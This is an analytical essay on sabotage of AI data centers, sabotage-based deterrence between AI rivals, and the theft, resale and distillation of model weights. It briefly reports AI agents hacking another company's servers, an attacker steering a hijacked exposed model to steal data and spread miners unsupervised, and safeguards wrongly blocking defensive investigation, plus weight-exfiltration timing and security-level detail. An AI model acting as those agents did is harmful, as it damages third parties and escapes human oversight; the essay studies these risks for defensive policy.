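More than six months after the attack, neither AWS's Bahrain region nor its Emirati region had fully recovered. In mid-September, AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two zones, including the one that had survived the first strikes. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that AWS planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

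Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. AWS had advised them in March to switch to other regions, and most of those in Bahrain moved before the April shutdown, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Customers who kept the only copy of their data in a lost zone could not get it back.

Iran earned no money from the strikes, but it may have made the Gulf less attractive to AI companies. The Emirates are considering splitting their planned 5-gigawatt campus among several sites and putting parts of it underground. OpenAI was expected to use a fifth of the campus but had signed no lease by September, though the strikes may not be the only reason. More attacks are possible, since *The New York Times* reported in October that the American and Israeli militaries had made plans for renewed strikes on Iran.

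The long outages give some support to a claim in Gladstone AI's 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, that cheap sabotage could disable leading data centers for months. The consultancy put the cost of one such attack in the tens of thousands of dollars, similar to common estimates for one Iranian attack drone. But Iran launched many drones and missiles to hit a few buildings, and it was already at war. Gladstone AI relied heavily on unnamed sources and understandably withheld the details of the attack, so outsiders can't check whether a small group could do the same to an American campus.

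### Data centers in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine had fought for more than four years before data centers became regular targets. On September 23, 2026, a Russian strike damaged one in Kyiv and cut off the internet for about 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). Russia then hit several more.

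Ukraine retaliated in October. América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios* gives the dates:

- October 8: a data center in Sasovo belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, with two of its three supercomputers
- October 9: a Yandex site in Kaluga
- October 11: a Yandex site in Vladimir
- October 14: a data center in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank
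- October 18: a St. Petersburg site that serves the social network VKontakte

Ukraine's target in Sasovo was initially unclear. The data center there shares its grounds with a machine-tool factory that supplies the arms industry, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. Given the later strikes, Ukraine probably wanted to hit the data center, though the factory may also have been a target.

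Yandex had practiced for the loss of one of its six data centers, but drones hit three in four days. The attacks interrupted payments, taxi bookings and online orders across Russia, and some courts postponed hearings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). By November, Yandex's cloud business had restored access to more than 97% of its customers' data. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that the company said damaged equipment made the other 2.84% unrecoverable. Customers who had used its backup service lost nothing.

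Replacing the machines may take much longer. Yandex's supercomputers used Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make hard for Russia to buy. Russian companies also had few places to move their work. Industry sources estimated that customers already used nearly 90% of the country's cloud capacity, and Russian law requires companies to keep data in Russia. Ukraine, by contrast, had stored critical data in allied countries, which limited the harm from Russian strikes.

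The shortage led President Vladimir Putin to claim some of the remaining capacity without seizing any buildings. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) describes a decree ordering private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity for Russian information services. The owners can keep using it until the government asks for it, but must then hand it over within 24 hours.

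Russia's defense ministry has justified its strikes by saying that Ukraine's armed forces used the sites. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports that the ministry said this about a data center in Dnipro that Russia attacked on December 2, and claimed that the center handled intelligence and satellite images. The laws of war give attackers a reason to make such claims. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* reports that Kubo Mačák, a specialist in those laws, told Politico that a data center is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it would bring a concrete military advantage.

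### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between countries competing to build advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

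Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A country that built it first might disarm its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, so its rivals would try to stop the project. They could start by spying on it and secretly interfering with training, then openly attack its computers or power supply, and finally bomb its data centers. If every government expected this, none would risk a bid for dominance.

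Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe a rough form of this deterrence already exists. To make it more stable, they recommend that countries build large data centers away from cities, allow some inspection of each other's projects and make clear how they would escalate.

The threat deters only if a rival would carry it out. Suppose a government expects 100 units of harm from a foreign project if it succeeds, and thinks it has a 20% chance of success. Sabotage that halves that chance would reduce the expected harm from 20 units to 10. A secret cyberattack is worthwhile if the likely retaliation would do 2 units of harm, but a missile strike is not if the retaliation would do 50. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why governments may find threats of covert sabotage easier to believe than threats of open attack.

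Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that AI progress is hard to observe, which is a problem for this kind of deterrence. A government can find large data centers with spies and satellites, but it might miss a discovery that makes training much more efficient. It might also mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, and could then start a needless war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that AI companies are easy to spy on and that deterrence doesn't require certainty about what a rival is doing.

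Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, researchers at the RAND Corporation, questioned the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM requires a country to attack first over something its rival might do later. That could encourage governments to strike early in a crisis.

Sabotage may also merely delay a project, since even the five largest campuses hold only about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that a delay is sometimes enough, since it gives a rival time to catch up or negotiate. A delay helps a rival less if it is years behind.

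The war in Ukraine offers a limited test of whether mutual vulnerability deters attacks on data centers. A pro-war Russian blogger quoted by The Kyiv Independent said that both countries had treated such attacks as an informal red line until Russia crossed it. If he is right, mutual vulnerability may have protected the data centers for a while, but it did not stop Russia from attacking first. Ukraine's retaliation did not end the Russian strikes. But the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war, so each had less to lose from escalation than the United States and China would in peacetime.

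Deterrence, like extortion, works only if the target expects to be left alone in return for complying. The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon's Bahrain site because of its military customers, not because anyone was training a dangerous model there. A country that limited its AI research could still lose data centers for such reasons, which weakens its incentive to comply.

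## Theft of model weights

A government that fears a rival's AI project could try to copy the finished model instead of bombing the data center where it runs. If the theft succeeded, both countries would have the model, and the victim might not notice for months. Competing companies and criminals might want a copy too. The weights seem similar to diamonds because they hold the results of work that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, yet can be carried in a pocket.

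### A model in a pocket

A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1.05 terabytes. A thief could send it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 14 minutes, or over a 100-megabit home connection in about 23 hours. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. At one byte each, they would take about 37 minutes to send over the faster connection.

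Per kilogram of the drive that holds them, a leading model's weights can cost far more to produce than ordinary rough diamonds cost to buy. RAND's study of how to protect weights (2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. On a 50-gram drive, that comes to about $1.6 billion a kilogram, more than 2,700 times the price of rough diamonds. However, this figure is based on what OpenAI paid to train the model, and a thief would get far less for the weights.

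Model weights are much harder to reach than diamonds in a riverbed, because a thief has to get past passwords, encryption and monitoring. They are more like the sorted stones at a deep mine, which an outsider can hardly get near but an employee might carry off. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

Because the weights file is so large, its owner can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold it. If special hardware capped the rate at 100 kilobytes a second, enough for thousands of words of answers, copying 1.05 terabytes would take about four months. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would help a great deal with little downside, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.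 The limits do not protect a second, less secure copy stored elsewhere.

### Why a stolen copy sells for so little

Someone who buys stolen model weights knows that the thief almost certainly still has a copy, whereas a thief who sells a diamond has to give it up.

The possibility of further copies lowers the price a thief can get for the first copy of a stolen model. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is worth $100 million to a company if no other thief or buyer has it, $30 million if one other company has it, and almost nothing if twenty do. A thief who could guarantee that he would sell only one copy might get nearly $100 million. But another copy costs him almost nothing to make, and no buyer can check that he has deleted his own. The first buyer could also resell the model. A company that expects one more sale will therefore pay at most $30 million, and a company that expects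 many will pay almost nothing.

The buyer also needs computers. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold the model with 1.05 trillion weights. Chinese dealers were charging $489,000 for such a server in 2025, so a small team could use a stolen model fairly cheaply, but serving millions of customers would take thousands of servers.

As another invented example, suppose a thief rents 1,000 H100 chips at $2 an hour each, or about $1.5 million a month. Companies that run free models on rented chips compete with each other, so assume they only just cover their costs. If customers would pay the thief 50% more because the stolen model is better than the free ones, his profit would start at about $730,000 a month. If that advantage shrank steadily to nothing over four months, he would make a total of about $1.5 million. With 100,000 chips he might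 make $150 million, but a company that can rent that many chips and find customers for them has easier ways to make money.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

The four months in that example come from Epoch AI, which compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found when the best closed model had been about as good. On average, that was four months earlier. Someone who stole a leading model on its release day could therefore expect about four months before anyone could download an equally good one for free, or about two months if he stole it two months after release.

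This bound is rough, partly because it depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's scores combine many benchmarks and are uncertain, so Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. The lag would be six months if the open model had to score higher than the closed one.

The true lag may be longer still. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the true gap is almost twice the gap measured by public benchmarks. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models, so a thief who took an unreleased one could stay ahead for longer.

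The lag also varies by skill and over time. Epoch AI found that it averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6–7 months for hacking and other cyber skills. The newsletter Interconnects points out that such comparisons test models in simple, standardized setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

A stolen model could also lose its commercial value before open models fully catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. A customer with an ordinary task has little reason to pay a thief extra for a slightly better model. A reasonable guess is that a stolen model would outclass free ones for four to eight months. Unlike a diamond thief, who can wait years for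 a buyer, the model's thief might have even less time than that to earn money from it.

### Leaks and trade secrets

As far as anyone knows, nobody made money from the two best-known leaks. In one, Meta offered its LLaMA models in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta could not get all the copies back. It released the next version, Llama 2, to almost everyone that July.

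In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a strong model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked the model, an old one that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Mensch responded mostly with a joke about giving Mistral credit.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It evidently doesn't count these leaks, in which people with permission to use the weights probably passed them on. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no thefts have happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

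Prosecutors have had more success with stolen designs. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied text from confidential files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account while he was working on technology ventures in China. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying its confidential files shortly after he accepted a job at OpenAI.

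A stolen method can be worth more than stolen weights because it also improves future models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who learned 16 months' worth of secret methods would in principle need only a quarter as much compute to reach the same performance. Methods are also harder to guard because an engineer can reveal one in conversation, whereas weights can stay on a few protected servers.

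### Learning from a model's answers

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without touching its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used this method, with 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, to turn the smallest LLaMA model into a chatbot for less than $600.

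The distilled model, trained on the original's answers, has its own weights and usually lacks some of the original's abilities. The original stays on its owner's computers. The distiller often pays for the answers, though the owner's terms may forbid using them to train a rival. Answers are cheap compared with training. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens (pieces of words), 10 billion tokens would cost $200,000.

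NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies took billions of tokens from these models, often through resellers that hid where the requests came from. They believe the Chinese government probably knew. In the most notable case, they say, Moonshot AI used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.AI had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year.

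Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so DeepSeek could have used those only for later updates. The models listed for Moonshot AI include one whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to use. The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At $20 per million tokens, though, even 100 billion tokens would add only $2 million.

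These problems don't refute the main accusation. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was investigating DeepSeek, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation in early 2026, though both compete with the firms they accused. American companies use distillation too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

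To find distillers, developers can look for accounts that send requests around the clock. The agencies advise giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers, though this would cheat any honest customer suspected by mistake.

If the accusations are true, distillation is one reason open models trail closed ones by only a few months, because the accused companies make many of the best open models. Effective measures against distillation could therefore make stolen weights more valuable, because open models would take longer to catch up.

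### RAND's five levels

Developers and governments often describe protection against theft in terms from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to obtain weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skills, then defined a security level (SL) that should stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
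|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in standard operations, of which they can run over 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | 8 |

The higher levels call for fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access and tighter limits on what any program can do with the file. They also call for encryption while the model is running, which would also make the weights harder to steal from a seized machine. A developer can't compensate for a gap in one defense by strengthening another, since even a perfect firewall wouldn't stop someone from bribing an engineer to steal the weights.

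The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the top. Some believed the measures for SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a priority operation by a top state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. A developer could keep a model on a completely isolated network, but then could not sell its answers over the internet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, sets out initial requirements for SL5, but nobody is known to meet them.

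Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached because this information isn't public, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly SL3, while others have made no public commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic said in 2025 that its new protections were aimed at criminal groups and most insiders but did not cover the most sophisticated attackers. Such commitments are also developers' own descriptions of their security.

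### What AI does for the thieves

RAND's classes are based on the assumption that skilled attacks need skilled people, but AI is making that less true. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study and now proposes a national effort to reach SL5, expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had ever measured.

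Developers can refuse hacking requests and ban customers who make them, but not once a model's weights are public. AISI therefore treats the lag of open models behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that this lag has shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open model was at about the level closed models had reached in March or April. Hackers may therefore soon have free models with skills close to those that alarmed AISI, if they don't already.

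In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack, so it used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses too, and a developer can use its best model before anyone else has it. This should help more against software attacks than against bribery or an employee with a grudge.

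### Who would want a stolen model

A state has the strongest reason to steal weights because it doesn't need to sell anything. It could use a leading model for hacking or weapons research on a few servers. If a rival's government used the same model, it could also study the model for weaknesses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage. But open models are only months behind the leading ones, so stealing a single released model would more likely erase months of advantage. The loss could be larger if the thief also took an unreleased model and the methods used to make it, or if AI progress became so fast that a few months decided a conflict.

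A competitor could sell a stolen model's answers or train its own model on them. It could also train on the stolen model's internal calculations, which make better training material than answers alone. But a company that does business in the United States would risk ruinous lawsuits, and its employees might report it. The owner might also recognize its model from hidden marks, which Mensch said the leaked Mistral model contained. Distilling a model without stealing it gives a competitor part of the same benefit with less risk.

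A criminal group would usually do better to steal access to a model than its weights. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, says that underground sellers offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription costs $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account.

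Other criminals use models that companies have left exposed on the internet. The security firm Symantec set up a decoy model that received more than 127,000 requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). One attacker instructed the model to find new victims, steal their data and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. A hijacker gets both the model and the computing power to run it at the victim's expense, whereas someone who stole the weights would still need to find servers.

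A criminal who stole weights might threaten to publish them unless the owner paid. As with threats of sabotage, the owner would have little reason to believe that one payment would end the extortion, since the thief could keep a copy.

### Little money, much danger

More copies lower the price of a stolen model but increase the danger from it. Suppose a model could help its users make a biological weapon, and each group with a copy has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. With one such group, the yearly risk is 0.1%. With 100 independent groups, it is about 9.5%, although by then a copy might cost nothing. These invented percentages illustrate why a developer might spend more on guarding weights than any thief could earn from them. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, said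 the company worried much more about powerful models spreading than about its intellectual property.

A thief could also train away a model's refusals and publish the result, and nobody could recall it. Anyone could do the same with weights that a developer publishes on purpose. Still, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging governments not to ban open weights, partly on the grounds that defenders need capable models too.

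Freely released weights resemble diffuse wealth. Nobody can charge much for a file that everyone can download, so the income goes to the many companies that run the model or build products with it, much as a coffee region's income is spread across thousands of farms. The comparison is imperfect because weights, unlike farmland, can be used by any number of companies at once.

A government can still get some control over this income, much as it could over coffee through a marketing board. The US telecommunications agency NTIA has noted that heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers. A government could tax those data centers or order them to stop running a model, but it could do much less about a small model on somebody's laptop.
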